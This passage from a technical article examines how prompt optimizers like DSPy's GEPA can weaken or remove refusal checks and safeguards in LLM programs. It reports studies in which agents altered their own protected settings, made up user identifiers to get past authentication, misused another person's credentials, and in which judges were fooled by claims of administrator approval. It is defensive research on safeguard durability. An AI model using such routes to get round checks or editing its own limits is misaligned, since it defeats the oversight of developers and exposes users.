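The result is less alarming if some attempts comply. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for choosing among attempts with an imperfect check. Let p be the probability that an attempt complies and f the false-pass rate, and assume for simplicity that the judge approves every compliant output. Each attempt then passes with probability s = p + f(1 − p), and it follows from the formula that a violation gets through with probability

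(f(1 − p) / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N].

With f = 5%, this gives:

| Attempts | No attempt complies | One in ten complies | Nine in ten comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 11.6% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 16.9% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 31.0% | 0.6% |

If the model usually declines a request, retries are almost harmless, because the model nearly always produces a compliant attempt before a false pass. Retries are dangerous for requests the model rarely declines, which are the ones where the bank most needs the check.

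The assumption of independent errors is doubtful, because attempts at the same request tend to resemble each other and the judge may well reach the same verdict on all of them. In the extreme case, the judge always errs on 5% of requests and never on the others, and the overall risk stays at 5% however many attempts there are. For BestOfN, the figures in the first column are therefore the worst case for an average false-pass rate of 5%. Refine could exceed them, because its hints give the model information about how the check works, and later attempts may then be better at passing it without being safer.

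A false-pass rate of 5% is also optimistic. Among the guards that Feng and colleagues tested, the lowest rate on the test set described above was 19%, which would make the worst case for three attempts about 47%.

Adding more judges doesn't reliably solve the problem. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to a set of maths problems passed at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote among such judges approves those answers almost every time. Voting makes the approved outputs less reliable if it increases approvals of wrong answers by a larger factor than approvals of correct ones, which happened on the maths problems but not on a set of science questions. Requiring every judge to approve can't increase approvals of wrong answers, but it rejects more correct ones.

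Stopping at the first failure has a cost as well. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 requests concern another customer, that the model always tries to answer, and that the judge wrongly rejects 2% of the legitimate answers. If errors are independent, the two policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Disclosures | Legitimate answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first failure | 25 | 190 |
| Up to three attempts | 71 | Practically none |

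A bank would probably accept 190 unnecessary refusals to avoid 46 disclosures, but that tradeoff might not be worthwhile for a recipe assistant with a rule of similar form. The judge rejects 475 disclosures and 190 legitimate answers on the first attempt, so 71% of the requests that get a second attempt are ones the program should decline.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a similar pattern in code generation. They used a limited set of unit tests as the check and a more thorough set to detect false passes. A correct program earned one point, and a wrong program that passed the check lost up to eight. The best number of attempts was often below ten even when extra attempts carried no penalty, because the problems that needed many attempts were mostly the hard ones, where false passes are more common. For some weak models,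 the best number was zero once the penalty for a false pass exceeded the reward for a correct program. Neither this work nor Iyengar's measured refusals, but the arithmetic applies to any fallible check.

The bank program, then, can retry when a reply has the wrong format, but it should decline at once when the judge finds a disclosure. In DSPy, this means putting the format check in the wrapper's reward function and calling the judge once, on the output that the wrapper returns.

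### Refusal probabilities for each prompt

All four designs leave the model as it is. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, instead build the refusal rule into the model by fine-tuning, which changes its weights and not its prompt. They keep the model close to a helpful reference model, subject to two constraints:

- P(refusal | x) ≥ ε_U for every unsafe prompt x
- P(refusal | x) ≤ ε_H for every safe prompt x

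These are the two halves of the refusal rule, with probabilities instead of true and false. Earlier methods mostly constrain the average over all prompts, so very confident refusals of easy prompts can make up for failures on hard ones. Hounie and colleagues give each training prompt its own penalty weight, which grows as long as the model breaks the constraint on that prompt. A relaxed version lets some prompts miss their thresholds with a penalty, which helps if a few constraints are unreasonably strict.

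They fine-tuned a Llama model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on unsafe prompts about violence, financial crime and privacy violations. The win rate below shows how often another model preferred its answers to harmless instructions over those of the starting model, with a correction for length:

| Method | Unsafe prompts refused | Win rate on harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0% | 50.0% |
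| SafeDPO, an existing method, at its safest setting | 74.7% | 15.7% |
| Average constraints, strictest setting | 100% | 41.2% |
| Constraints on each prompt | 99.8% | 45.0% |
| Relaxed constraints, loosest setting | 21.0% | 49.9% |

With constraints on each prompt, the model refused almost as often as with the strictest average constraints and stayed more helpful. The worst violations were also smaller, averaging 0.09 among the worst 5% of test prompts, compared with 0.31 for average constraints. But Hounie and colleagues counted refusals by checking for four common opening phrases, which has the weaknesses described above, and the win rate reflects over-refusal only indirectly.

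A second experiment tested a more ordinary reason to decline. A small model had to choose between calling a tool, asking for missing information, saying that it lacked the right tool, and answering directly, which in this test meant making something up. Average constraints gave an F1 score of 87.1 for recognizing that the tool was missing and 60.2 for asking follow-up questions, and the second score varied widely between runs. Constraints on each prompt gave 79.1 and 77.2. A bank assistant faces the same choice when a customer asks about "the joint account" without saying which one, and if it has learned to decline too readily, it won't ask which account the customer means.

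The word "every" in the two constraints refers to the training prompts. In an early experiment on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, fine-tuning changed the probabilities on the training prompts as intended, but on the test prompts they were almost the same as without the constraints. Hounie and colleagues then built their training set from a larger collection, keeping only examples on which at least three annotators had agreed unanimously. The good results in the table come from that cleaner set. Annotators would probably disagree about a bank's difficult requests, such as a daughter asking about the account she manages for her father.

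## Whether the optimizer can rewrite the constraint

A refusal condition that works when the developer writes it can be weaker, or missing, after compiling. An optimizer can edit some parts of a program and not others, so a rule's durability depends on where the developer puts it:

| Where the rule is | What the optimizer can do to it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction that the optimizer may edit | Reword it or drop it | The model may ignore even the original wording |
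| Frozen text | Nothing | New text elsewhere in the prompt can contradict it |
| Term in the metric | Nothing, but it can trade a lower score on this term for a higher total | The rule has no effect once the program is in use |
| Check in the developer's code | Nothing | The check may be wrong or test too little |
| Check in code that the optimizer may edit | Rewrite it, move it or delete it | A version without the check may score higher |

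Rivest and Miller recommend using instructions and signatures to describe what should happen, code to enforce what must happen, and evaluations to show what good results look like. Rivest's example is a program that extracts the tax from farm invoices. If the first extraction finds no tax, the code runs a second one with step-by-step reasoning. If the amount is negative, the code raises an exception so that a person can look at the invoice. Rivest wants these rules to hold however capable the model becomes. Evaluations are for qualities that are hard to put into words or code, much as Rivest learned to recognize a maple from examples because his father couldn't explain how he recognized one.

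This division protects a rule only if the code enforcing it is outside the optimizer's search. Nearly all DSPy code is, except the code inside `dspy.Flex`, which Miller previews in the same talk. A program can now contain both fixed and editable code, so rules that must hold should be in the fixed code.

### What an optimizer can reach in an ordinary program

According to DSPy's *Modules*, an optimizer finds the editable parts of a program by searching the module's attributes for objects marked as parameters. A `dspy.Predict` is a parameter, but a plain setting such as `self.max_iters = 5` is not. The developer's `if` statements are not parameters either, including the bank program's check that an account belongs to the customer.

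A judge is easier to change by accident. Even if the code that calls it doesn't change, the judge's own instruction is text inside a `Predict`, and the optimizer can rewrite it if the developer stores the judge in the program as `self.judge`. A more lenient judge rejects fewer answers, which may well raise the score if few of the examples contain forbidden requests. The judge in the bank example was a global variable outside the program, so the optimizer wouldn't find it.

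The developer can also freeze a sub-module by setting its `_compiled` flag to true, but this has no effect on a bare `Predict`. DSPy's source code checks the flag only on attributes that aren't parameters, and a `Predict` is a parameter. To freeze it, the developer has to put the `Predict` inside another module and set the flag on that module.

### The same rule as text and as code

In *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, Hossain and Mahmud (2026) compared written and coded versions of a rule meant to protect six settings that limited agents, such as where they could write files and who could message them. The agents had a tool for changing their own settings. Some requests named the setting to change. Others described only a goal, such as reaching the agent from a laptop on the same wifi, and changing a protected setting was the shortest way to achieve it.

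These are the numbers of protected changes that OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna saved, out of 36 requests of each kind:

| Protection | Request describes a goal | Request names the setting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 17 |
| Prompt that names the forbidden settings | 10 | 0 |
| Prompt that describes the forbidden effects | 0 | 19 |
| Check in code | 0 | 0 |

Each written prohibition worked only on requests phrased in similar terms. A prompt with both prohibitions did better but still let through 4 of 36 requests, compared with 12 without protection in the same run. The exact rates are uncertain because each cell in the table is based on six requests repeated six times.

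The zeros for the coded check follow directly from its code. The models attempted a protected change in 65 of the 167 cases with the check, so the check had something to block. But it covers only the settings tool, and an agent with command-line access could edit the settings file directly.

These tests did not use an optimizer, but they are relevant because an optimizer can reword instructions. Rewording a prohibition can change which requests it blocks, even if the new wording looks equally strict. An optimizer would detect this change only if its examples included requests phrased in both ways.

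### When the optimizer writes the code

DSPy 3.3, released in August 2026, added `dspy.Flex`. According to DSPy's *Flex*, GEPA optimizes the entire source code of a Flex module. The reflection model receives the current source, the signature, examples of failures and the metric's feedback, and writes a complete replacement.

The module in DSPy's example starts as a single model call that reads an invoice and returns the total in cents. GEPA might replace that call with one that extracts only the quantities and prices, followed by a line of Python that computes the total.

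GEPA can change the number and type of model calls, their instructions, the control flow between them and any helper functions. It can't change the signature, the developer-provided tools or the limit on model calls, which is 100 per run by default. The generated code can't choose a different language model or run the evaluation functions, and the default sandbox gives it no access to files or the network. During compilation, an output that doesn't fit its declared type gets the failure score.

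The optimizer can change the wording of a refusal rule even though the signature is fixed. The reflection model writes new instructions for the calls inside the module, so the sentence "Decline if the question is about another customer" may not appear in any prompt after the first rewrite.

A check inside the module has to earn its place in the score. Suppose that a Flex makes one call to write an answer and another to a judge that replaces forbidden answers with refusals. One of DSPy's example metrics, meant to encourage cheaper programs, gives 1 point for a correct output and subtracts 0.15 for each model call. If the program with the judge is always right, it scores 0.70. If v is the share of requests on which the program needs the judge, the version without it scores

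0.85 × (1 − v).

This is more than 0.70 unless v is above about 18%. If 5% of the bank's requests concern another customer and the model always tries to answer them, the version without the judge scores 0.81, so the optimizer selects it. DSPy's guidance is to keep the penalty small compared with the reward for correctness. Here, the optimizer would keep the judge only if the penalty were below about 0.048 per call.

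A check outside the Flex doesn't have this problem:

```python
class Bank(dspy.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.assistant = dspy.Flex(
            "records: str, question: str -> answer: str")

    def forward(self, customer, account, question):
        if account not in customer.accounts:
            return dspy.Prediction(
                answer="I can only discuss your own accounts.")
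        return self.assistant(records=load(account),
                              question=question)
```

GEPA can replace everything inside `self.assistant`, but it does not search over the `forward` method of `Bank`. Under DSPy's documented design, it therefore cannot edit the gate.

This protection has a few gaps that the developer has to close:

- If the Flex has a lookup tool that can read every account, the generated code can call it with any account number. The tool itself should test the number against the list for the logged-in customer. Tools run outside the sandbox, so GEPA can't edit them.
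- A developer can replace the default sandbox with `dspy.LocalInterpreter`, which gives the generated code the same access to files as the person running it. The code could then, in principle, overwrite the file that contains the gate.
- A check on the output tests only what the module returns. The generated code could end with `answer.split()[0]`, which passes the one-word check on every question and turns "San José" into "San".

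DSPy still marks Flex as experimental, and its documentation gives no measurements of whether GEPA keeps or removes checks.

Other systems that edit their own code use a similar separation. In *PACE* (2026), an agent can rewrite much of its own program but can't edit or delete the functions that call the language model, because doing so would break the evaluation's logging and timing. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey of such systems, recommends that the editable part never control its own permissions, grading or audit logs.

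### How checks disappear from code

*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that checks in editable code can be lost, although the study used repeated requests instead of an optimizer with a metric. Language models revised 24 short programs over ten rounds, following requests such as adding features or making the code faster. In one case, a model asked to simplify the code deleted a function that validated user input. A security scanner did not flag the deletion, because the remaining code matched none of its patterns for known vulnerabilities.

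To detect such losses, Chen and colleagues had a separate language model review the code before and after the ten rounds. With GPT-5-Nano, 12.5% of the revision sequences ended with more security defects than they started with, compared with 20.8% when the researchers rejected every revision in which the scanner found a new vulnerability. If there were 96 sequences, the usual number per model in this work, the increase would be eight sequences and could be chance, but there is no sign that the scanner prevented these losses.

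The paper's method reduced the share to 2.1%. It lists the parts of the code that look important for security and rejects a revision if a critical one is missing. It recognizes some functions by names such as `validate_user_input` and others by their position between user input and a sensitive operation, such as a database query. With this stricter test, the models completed only 77% of the requested changes, compared with 100% without protection.

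The list can also weaken over time. Less important entries expire after five or ten rounds if the code they protect is gone. If the system repeatedly accepts revisions that violate an entry, it lowers that entry's priority or turns it into a warning. This prevents an outdated entry from blocking every revision, but a check can also lose its protection without any decision by the developer.

Code that an optimizer can edit doesn't always become less safe. In *HASTE* (2026), a search for programs that resist attacks consistently produced a mix of written guidance and coded checks. One generated program, for instance, had to read the state of a system before changing it. This is probably because the search aimed at safety, whereas a check that rarely matters adds little to a score for speed or correct answers.

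### Masked deletions

When several safeguards overlap, an optimizer can remove one without any visible increase in harm. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studied this with an agent in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The agent carries out tasks for one user and has notes with login details. In the tasks designed to reveal harm, the login for the app the agent needs belongs to someone else.

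Four written safeguards are meant to prevent misuse:

- Each note names the login's owner.
- The agent compares a stored login with the user's own before using it.
- After logging in, the agent checks whose account it has opened.
- A general rule permits only the user's own credentials.

Ordinary code checks each run for actions with another person's access and for changes to that person's account, so the results don't depend on a judge. These are the misuse rates on 30 tasks, in percent:

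| Safeguards present | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0 | 0 |
| Owner's name only | 0 | 13.3 |
| Comparison of logins only | 1.7 | 60.0 |
| Check after login only | 45.0 | 40.0 |
| General rule only | 23.3 | 46.7 |
| None | 73.3 | 60.0 |

The 45.0% for the check after login is misleading, because the audit counts the check itself as misuse. Without those cases it is 5.0%.

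So and colleagues call a set of safeguards protected if the misuse rate, h, is at most 5%. A deletion is masked if it removes a safeguard from a protected set and the set stays protected. With DeepSeek, the owner's name and the comparison of logins are each enough on their own to protect the set, so deleting one is masked as long as the other remains.

What the deletion reduces is the margin, the smallest number of deletions that would leave the agent unprotected. For a set of safeguards T, it is

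m(T) = min { |T ∖ T′| : T′ ⊆ T and h(T′) > 0.05 }.

The full set has a margin of two. Deleting the owner's name reduces the margin to one, although DeepSeek behaves almost exactly as before. A test on four harm tasks would reveal a masked deletion at most 1 − 0.95⁴ = 19% of the time, and only about 6% of the time at the 1.6% rate of new misuse that the researchers measured.

They then ran 411 improvement loops, in AppWorld and in a simulated system for deleting old server data. In each round, an edit is tested on a batch of tasks, and an acceptance rule determines whether to keep it. In 393 of the loops, every proposed edit deleted one safeguard. These loops measure how acceptance rules respond to such deletions, but not how often a real optimizer would propose them.

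With DeepSeek in AppWorld, loops that kept any higher-scoring edit ended unprotected within eight rounds in 5 of 6 runs. Most of the accepted deletions had scored higher by luck. The final versions completed 36% of new ordinary tasks, compared with 40% for the original, so removing the safeguards had not improved performance. When the acceptance rule required a statistically significant improvement, none of the six runs ended unprotected.

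A significance test offers less protection if a safeguard really does reduce the score. Let g be the true gain from deleting it, σ the standard deviation of the change on each task, n the number of tasks in the batch, and z = g√n / σ. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability of accepting the deletion is approximately

- Φ(z) if any higher score is enough, and
- Φ(z − 1.645) if the gain must be significant at the 5% level.

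For example, if σ is 0.4 and the safeguard lowers task success by ten percentage points, the significance test accepts the deletion 30% of the time with 20 tasks, 47% with 40 and 86% with 120. A larger batch makes the test more likely to detect that the program scores better without the safeguard. The server simulation showed the same pattern. When asking the owner for confirmation lowered the score by 15 points, all six loops with 20-task batches kept their protection, and all six with 40-task batches lost it.

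Adding a harm penalty to the metric solves only part of the problem. When So and colleagues applied one to the decisions they had recorded in AppWorld, the acceptance rate for deletions that left the agent unprotected fell from 42% to 17% as the penalty increased. The rate for masked deletions fell only from 57% to 56%, because the batches contained almost no new harm to penalize.

The lost margin matters if the developer later switches to another model. Some final versions were still protected with DeepSeek. When these were run with Qwen3-30B, the ones from loops without a significance test misused credentials in 30% of runs, compared with 0.4% for the ones from loops with the test. But Qwen3-30B completes only about 5% of the ordinary tasks, so few developers would choose it for this job. With two models that are more capable, the difference was only 2.5 percentage points.

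### Three GEPA runs

So and colleagues also ran GEPA itself three times in AppWorld, with task success as the only score. GEPA could edit the heading above the notes, the template for each note, the credential rules and a section for tips. It tried 45 rewrites of the credential rules and kept seven as candidates. All three final versions still had the original rules word for word, and none caused any misuse with DeepSeek.

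One of the three final versions was identical to the starting text. The other two had a new note template that told the agent to log in with the stored credentials, in one case "as {owner} whenever needed". With DeepSeek, the credential rules still prevented misuse. With Qwen3-30B, the agent misused credentials in 2 of 40 runs under one of these versions and 5 of 40 under the other, compared with 0 of 80 under the starting text. Someone reviewing only the credential rules would have missed the conflict, because GEPA had put the new instruction in the note template.

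The evidence is weak. The misuse occurred on only two of the 20 tasks in one version and three in the other, and the researchers didn't restore the old template to see whether it would stop. One version also had more than 3,000 characters of new tips. The two versions succeeded on 35% and 45% of new tasks, compared with 40% for the original, so there is no clear sign that GEPA improved the program.

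Some written safeguards may also be unnecessary with strong models. In a simulated shop, So and colleagues deleted the instruction to ask customers for confirmation, and DeepSeek still asked before all 136 changes it made. An optimizer could delete such an instruction with no visible effect, and the deletion would matter only if the developer switched to a model that doesn't ask by default.

### Freezing text and testing behavior

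The simplest defense is to restore the safety text after every edit. A study by So and colleagues tested this in four loops in which a model could otherwise rewrite the text freely. All four final versions kept the original safeguards and completed 72.5% of the ordinary tasks on average, more than any other group of such loops. The final versions led to misuse in none of the runs with DeepSeek and in 1.9% of the runs with Qwen3-30B.

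Freezing the instructions preserved their wording but did not guarantee that the model would follow them. One loop added a tip that discouraged "extra profile/account checks", which contradicts the frozen instruction to check the account after logging in. The developer also has to know which text affects safety. In the GEPA runs, freezing the credential rules would have changed nothing in the final versions, because those rules survived anyway. Freezing the note template as well would have kept the new login instruction out of it.

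*Gate Presence Is Not a Safety Invariant* (Kumar, Talreja and Jha, 2026) proposes testing how safety checks behave. According to So and colleagues, the paper's "semantic floor" requires an edited check to behave like a reference version, not merely to be present. For the bank program, this could mean running the old and new checks on the same requests and rejecting the new one if it permits anything the old one blocked. This would catch a check that kept its name but now approves everything.

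A masked deletion can still pass, since it hardly changes the program's behavior with the current model. So and colleagues estimated by calculation, without running new loops, that a floor requiring every new version to remain protected would prevent harm with DeepSeek but reduce the margin from two to about one. With Qwen3-30B, the expected misuse rate after eight rounds would be 27.5%.

They therefore tested a rule that also simulates safeguard failures, removing each remaining safeguard in turn and accepting an edit only if the agent stays protected every time. None of the six AppWorld loops with this rule ended unprotected, and misuse with Qwen3-30B was 3.7%, compared with 47.9% for loops that kept any higher-scoring edit. But the extra tests take a lot of compute, and where safeguards reduced task success, the rule lowered it by 35 percentage points. The rule also let a model weaken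 the wording of one safeguard in all three loops with free rewriting, because it checks whether the safeguards protect the agent, not whether their wording has changed.

### When the fixed rule is wrong

Optimizing a program or changing its model doesn't alter the checks in the developer's code, so any mistakes in them remain. In Rivest's tax program, for example, the line `if not pred.taxes` is meant to detect a failed extraction, but Python also treats the number zero as false. When an invoice has no tax, the correct answer of zero triggers a second, slower extraction, which could replace it with a wrong amount. A better model or a better prompt for the first extraction can't prevent this, because the mistake is in the developer's code.

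Fixed rules can also block too much. For five of the six protected settings, Hossain and Mahmud's check rejects every change, including one that would restrict the agent further, because the code can't always determine whether a new limit is narrower or wider. It also rejects changes from the owner, since the tool can't distinguish the owner from a stranger, so the owner has to edit the file by hand.

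The same applies to the code that grades a program. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that can edit much of its own program. Before grading, the system rejects any edit to protected files. Even so, two tests the human operator wrote remained exploitable for a full iteration, until someone fixed them.

Optimization scores don't easily reveal such mistakes. Suppose a daughter has legal authority over her father's account, but the bank's gate checks only a list of accounts in her own name. If three of 100 validation examples are like this, every candidate program fails the same three. The candidates' ranking doesn't change, and the optimizer still returns the highest-scoring one. The developer can look for the problem in the validation examples that every candidate fails.

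After correcting the rule, the developer should also rescore the old candidates. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* warns that when safety rules become stricter, stored scores go out of date, and a search that relies on them can keep an unsafe version.

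## Where checkable rules fall short of safe behavior

Code can test each reply against a rule such as "never print another customer's account number." Testing "treat two wordings of the same question alike" requires comparing replies, so a check that sees only one reply can't do it. Other requirements depend on context, on cases nobody foresaw, or on how well the program declines.

### What a check on one run can enforce

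Security researchers identified some of these limits long before language models. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and many operating system access controls work this way.

Schneider proves that such a monitor can enforce only "safety properties", a technical term that has little to do with harm. A safety property applies to each run of the program separately, and any run that violates it does so at a specific step, after which nothing can undo the violation. Let Γ be the set of permitted runs and σ[..i] the first i steps of a run σ. Then Γ is a safety property if, for every σ outside Γ, there is a step i such that every run beginning with σ[..i] is also outside Γ.

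One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only needs to track whether the program has read a file, and if it has, block the next attempt to send. Similarly, a rule against printing an account number is broken once the last digit is printed, and a later apology doesn't undo the violation.

A safety property can't require that something good eventually happens. In another of Schneider's examples, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else before delivering, but it can't guarantee delivery, because the seller may halt. The helpfulness half of a refusal condition has the same problem. A monitor may detect that the bank's program is refusing a legitimate question, but stopping the program also leaves the customer without an answer. A program that always refuses still satisfies the safety half,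 because blocking more runs never breaks a safety property.

Retries like DSPy's don't change this. Schneider notes that telling a program about a violation so that it can try a different step doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable rules.

A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties because it can't prevent the violation. A rule that no user may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds is broken at a definite moment, but the monitor can't stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, therefore separates the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The bank's program can block a transfer it is about to make, but it can't block what a customer does with a balance already on the screen.

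### Rules that compare runs

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, extend the theory to rules about sets of runs. An ordinary property specifies which runs are permitted. A hyperproperty specifies which systems are permitted, where a system is the set of all its possible runs. Here is how some rules for the bank program fit into the theory:

| Rule | What shows a violation | Technical name |
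|---|---|---|
| Never print another customer's account number | One run | Safety property |
| Treat paraphrases alike | Two runs | 2-safety hyperproperty |
| Never reveal all four parts of a security code, even in separate chats | Up to four runs | 4-safety hyperproperty |
| Refuse fewer than 2% of legitimate requests | No finite number of runs | Liveness hyperproperty |

The last rule resembles Clarkson and Schneider's example of a limit on the mean response time over all runs. If the program has refused 50 of its first 100 legitimate requests, answering the next 2,401 would bring the rate below 2%. A log can therefore provide strong evidence that the program breaks the rule, but not proof. The developer could substitute "never refuse a legitimate request", which applies to each run separately but is much stricter.

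Adding a check can also break a rule that limits a rate. An extra filter can't make a program print more account numbers, but it can make the program refuse more legitimate requests. If the program refuses 1% of legitimate requests and a new judge wrongly withholds 2% of the remaining answers, the refusal rate rises to about 3%, which may exceed a limit the program used to meet.

Rules about a fixed number of runs are easier to handle. Clarkson and Schneider prove that any k-safety hyperproperty of a program is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies running side by side. For paraphrases, the developer can put two calls in one module and test the pair:

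```python
class Pair(dspy.Module):
    def __init__(self, assistant):
        super().__init__()
        self.assistant = assistant

    def forward(self, records, question, paraphrase):
        a = self.assistant(records=records, question=question)
        b = self.assistant(records=records, question=paraphrase)
        return dspy.Prediction(first=a.reply, second=b.reply)

def alike(example, pred, trace=None):
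    return pred.first.kind == pred.second.kind
```

The metric `alike` is now an ordinary check on one output. It tests only the paraphrases in the data, and it passes a program that discloses a neighbor's balance both times, so the developer still needs the other checks. Replies can also differ at random. A program that declines each wording 90% of the time treats them alike, yet its two replies will differ in 18% of pairs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). To distinguish this from real inconsistency, the developer has to run each wording several times and compare the refusal rates.

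Comparing runs can also reveal leaks that are invisible in any single run. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that may disclose when its user is free but not why the user is busy. The assistant offers slot 10 in a run where the busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 in a run where it is a confidential interview. Each offer is fine on its own, but the difference shows that the confidential reason may have influenced the choice.

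Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor can't detect any such leak if it examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm. Each run complies when considered alone, so flagging it would be a false alarm. A better model doesn't help, because the proof doesn't depend on how the monitor decides.

Nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also served as judges on ten versions of the scheduling case, with three repetitions each. When the judges evaluated each action separately, eight never blocked anything in the leaking runs. The ninth blocked something in 3 of 30 cases, about as often as in harmless runs. All nine blocked an obvious violation every time, so leniency alone doesn't explain these results. When the same models received both runs together, eight detected the leak in all 30 cases and Llama-4-Maverick in 17.

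A comparison can also be wrong. Pandey and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked the reasons in this way, and their first analysis wrongly showed a leak. The assistant had offered the same slots in both conditions, but the analysis had counted a difference in wording as a leak. After correcting the analysis, they found no leak in 80 trials.

Preventing the leak may be simpler than detecting it. If the model that proposes the slots receives only the free and busy times, the reasons can't influence its choice. The bank's gate works the same way when it declines without loading the records. However, the model then can't use the withheld information for legitimate purposes either, such as keeping the hour before an interview free.

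### When the meaning depends on context

Whether an output breaks a rule often depends on context as well as wording. The answer "Yes" is harmless when a customer asks "Has my new card been sent?", but it discloses information about somebody else's account when the question is "Has my sister been paid this month?" In an example from Lee and colleagues, a hospital wants summaries that leave out patients' personal details but include the names of the attending physicians. A pattern that finds names would match both patients' and physicians' names.

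A judge can take the conversation into account, but how well it does so depends on the model. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, tested this with 123 actions by simulated assistants. Each action came in two versions with identical text, which differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from untrusted content that a tool had returned. Ray measured how often a judge rated the unauthorized version as riskier, counting ties as half, so that guessing would give 50%. A model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 50.0%, one with 3 billion scored 56.1%, and one with 7 billion scored 96.7%. Even the largest is small by current standards, so the result suggests that capable judges can use this kind of context well.

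The judge's threshold trades off missed violations against false alarms. Ray had 23 judges score 132 short instructions, 35 of them attacks, and set thresholds with a statistical method that limits the expected miss rate. At a 10% limit, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of harmless instructions. At a 5% limit, every judge blocked every instruction.

The 5% result probably reflects the size of the test more than the quality of the judges. Ray calibrated each threshold on half of the attacks, 17 or 18 examples. The standard form of the method adds one hypothetical miss to the count, so even a judge that misses none of 18 examples gets a bound of 1/19, or 5.3%. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 1%, a developer would need at least 99 labeled violations that resemble the ones that occur in use.

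The context can also mislead a judge. Ray added a short claim of administrator approval to the text given to the judges. This raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges, although the instruction hadn't changed.

In a test with a working agent, Ray placed a judge in front of every tool call. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4 in 949 episodes, but the judge blocked 78% of all calls, and task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more lenient judge blocked 12% of calls and left 30 successful attacks, a reduction that could be due to chance. In another test of 389 tasks, some attacks succeeded only when a judge was present, five with the strict judge and 22 with the lenient one. Blocking a call changes what the agent tries next, so the judge's accuracy on a fixed set of examples doesn't fully predict its effect in use.

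Code can account for context exactly when it can record the relevant information, such as a running total. In another experiment by Pandey and colleagues, a calendar assistant was allowed to disclose only a limited amount in total. Each disclosure was acceptable alone, but the model Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the user's stated purpose only reduced the violations to 20. A guard that kept a running total prevented all violations and blocked nothing in 120 harmless runs.

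### Cases nobody foresaw

Schneider warns that a correct rule about sending messages must cover every way a program can send one, and that there may be many, some of them deeply hidden. Natural language has even more ways to express the same thing. If the bank's check looks for digits from another customer's records, it blocks "£1,204" but not "about twelve hundred pounds".

An optimizer can make a program exploit such a gap regularly. Suppose one prompt makes the program decline questions about neighbors, and another makes it give rounded balances in words. Both pass the check for digits. If the metric also rewards informative answers, the second prompt scores higher and the optimizer selects it. The tweet experiments showed a mild version of this, as the score rose while the tweets became duller. Refine's run-time hints come from the check's source code and could have a similar effect.

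Agents can also find gaps in the rules without an optimizer. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and enforce safety rules, describes models that made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks. When a check blocked the direct route, they found other unsafe routes. The bank's gate protects against made-up identifiers only if the customer's identity comes from the login session rather than from the model.

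Having a model write the rules doesn't solve the problem. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, asked OpenAI's o1 to write rules for agents that run code, control a robot or drive a car. Some rules were too narrow, such as one meant to protect configuration files that covered the files in the examples but not similar ones. Others were too broad, such as one that banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. A rule for the car required it to stop suddenly whenever an obstacle was within five meters.

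For the robot, Wang and colleagues report 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall. That recall would mean the rules missed about three in ten hazardous tasks, but elsewhere they describe 95.56% as the share of hazardous tasks that the rules stopped, so the true miss rate is unclear.

Their own rule for pouring is safer because it lists the objects that may get wet, such as houseplants, and stops the robot from pouring onto anything else. If the robot encounters an object nobody anticipated, it may refuse unnecessarily, but it won't ruin a laptop. The bank's list of the customer's own accounts works the same way. Listing what is allowed is a good default for actions, but it is much harder to do for language because nobody can list every acceptable sentence.

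Organizations can also add rules as they learn. Zhang, whose framework keeps rules in versioned files, acknowledges that the system will reliably converge on a flawed rule if given one. He proposes adding a test for every new edge case found in use. This should steadily improve the rules, but only for failures that somebody notices, and the first such failure may already have done harm.

### Partial help, explanation and referral

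A good reply to a risky request often declines part of it and still offers some help, but the refusal condition checks only whether the reply declines. If a daughter asks for her father's balance, "I can't help with that" satisfies the bank's rule. A better refusal would also tell her how to register as his legal representative, but the rule scores both replies the same.

When OpenAI trained GPT-5, it moved away from teaching the model either to comply or to refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) compared two requests for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance. One sounded like an engineering exercise and the other slightly more suspicious. OpenAI's o3, which had been trained the older way, answered the first in full and refused the second. A paired check could detect this inconsistency, but requiring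 consistency alone wouldn't determine which reply was right.

Their alternative, called safe-completion, has three kinds of response:

- The model answers fully if the request is harmless.
- It gives general guidance without operational details if the topic is restricted but not forbidden.
- It declines, explains why and suggests alternatives if it can't safely help even in part.

Training uses two reward models, which are in effect judges. One scores how helpful the response is, h, and the other how well it complies with the safety policy, s, both from 0 to 1. The reward is h × s. Helpfulness can come from doing what the user asked or from a clear refusal with useful alternatives. With made-up scores, the responses to a restricted request might compare like this:

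| Response | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
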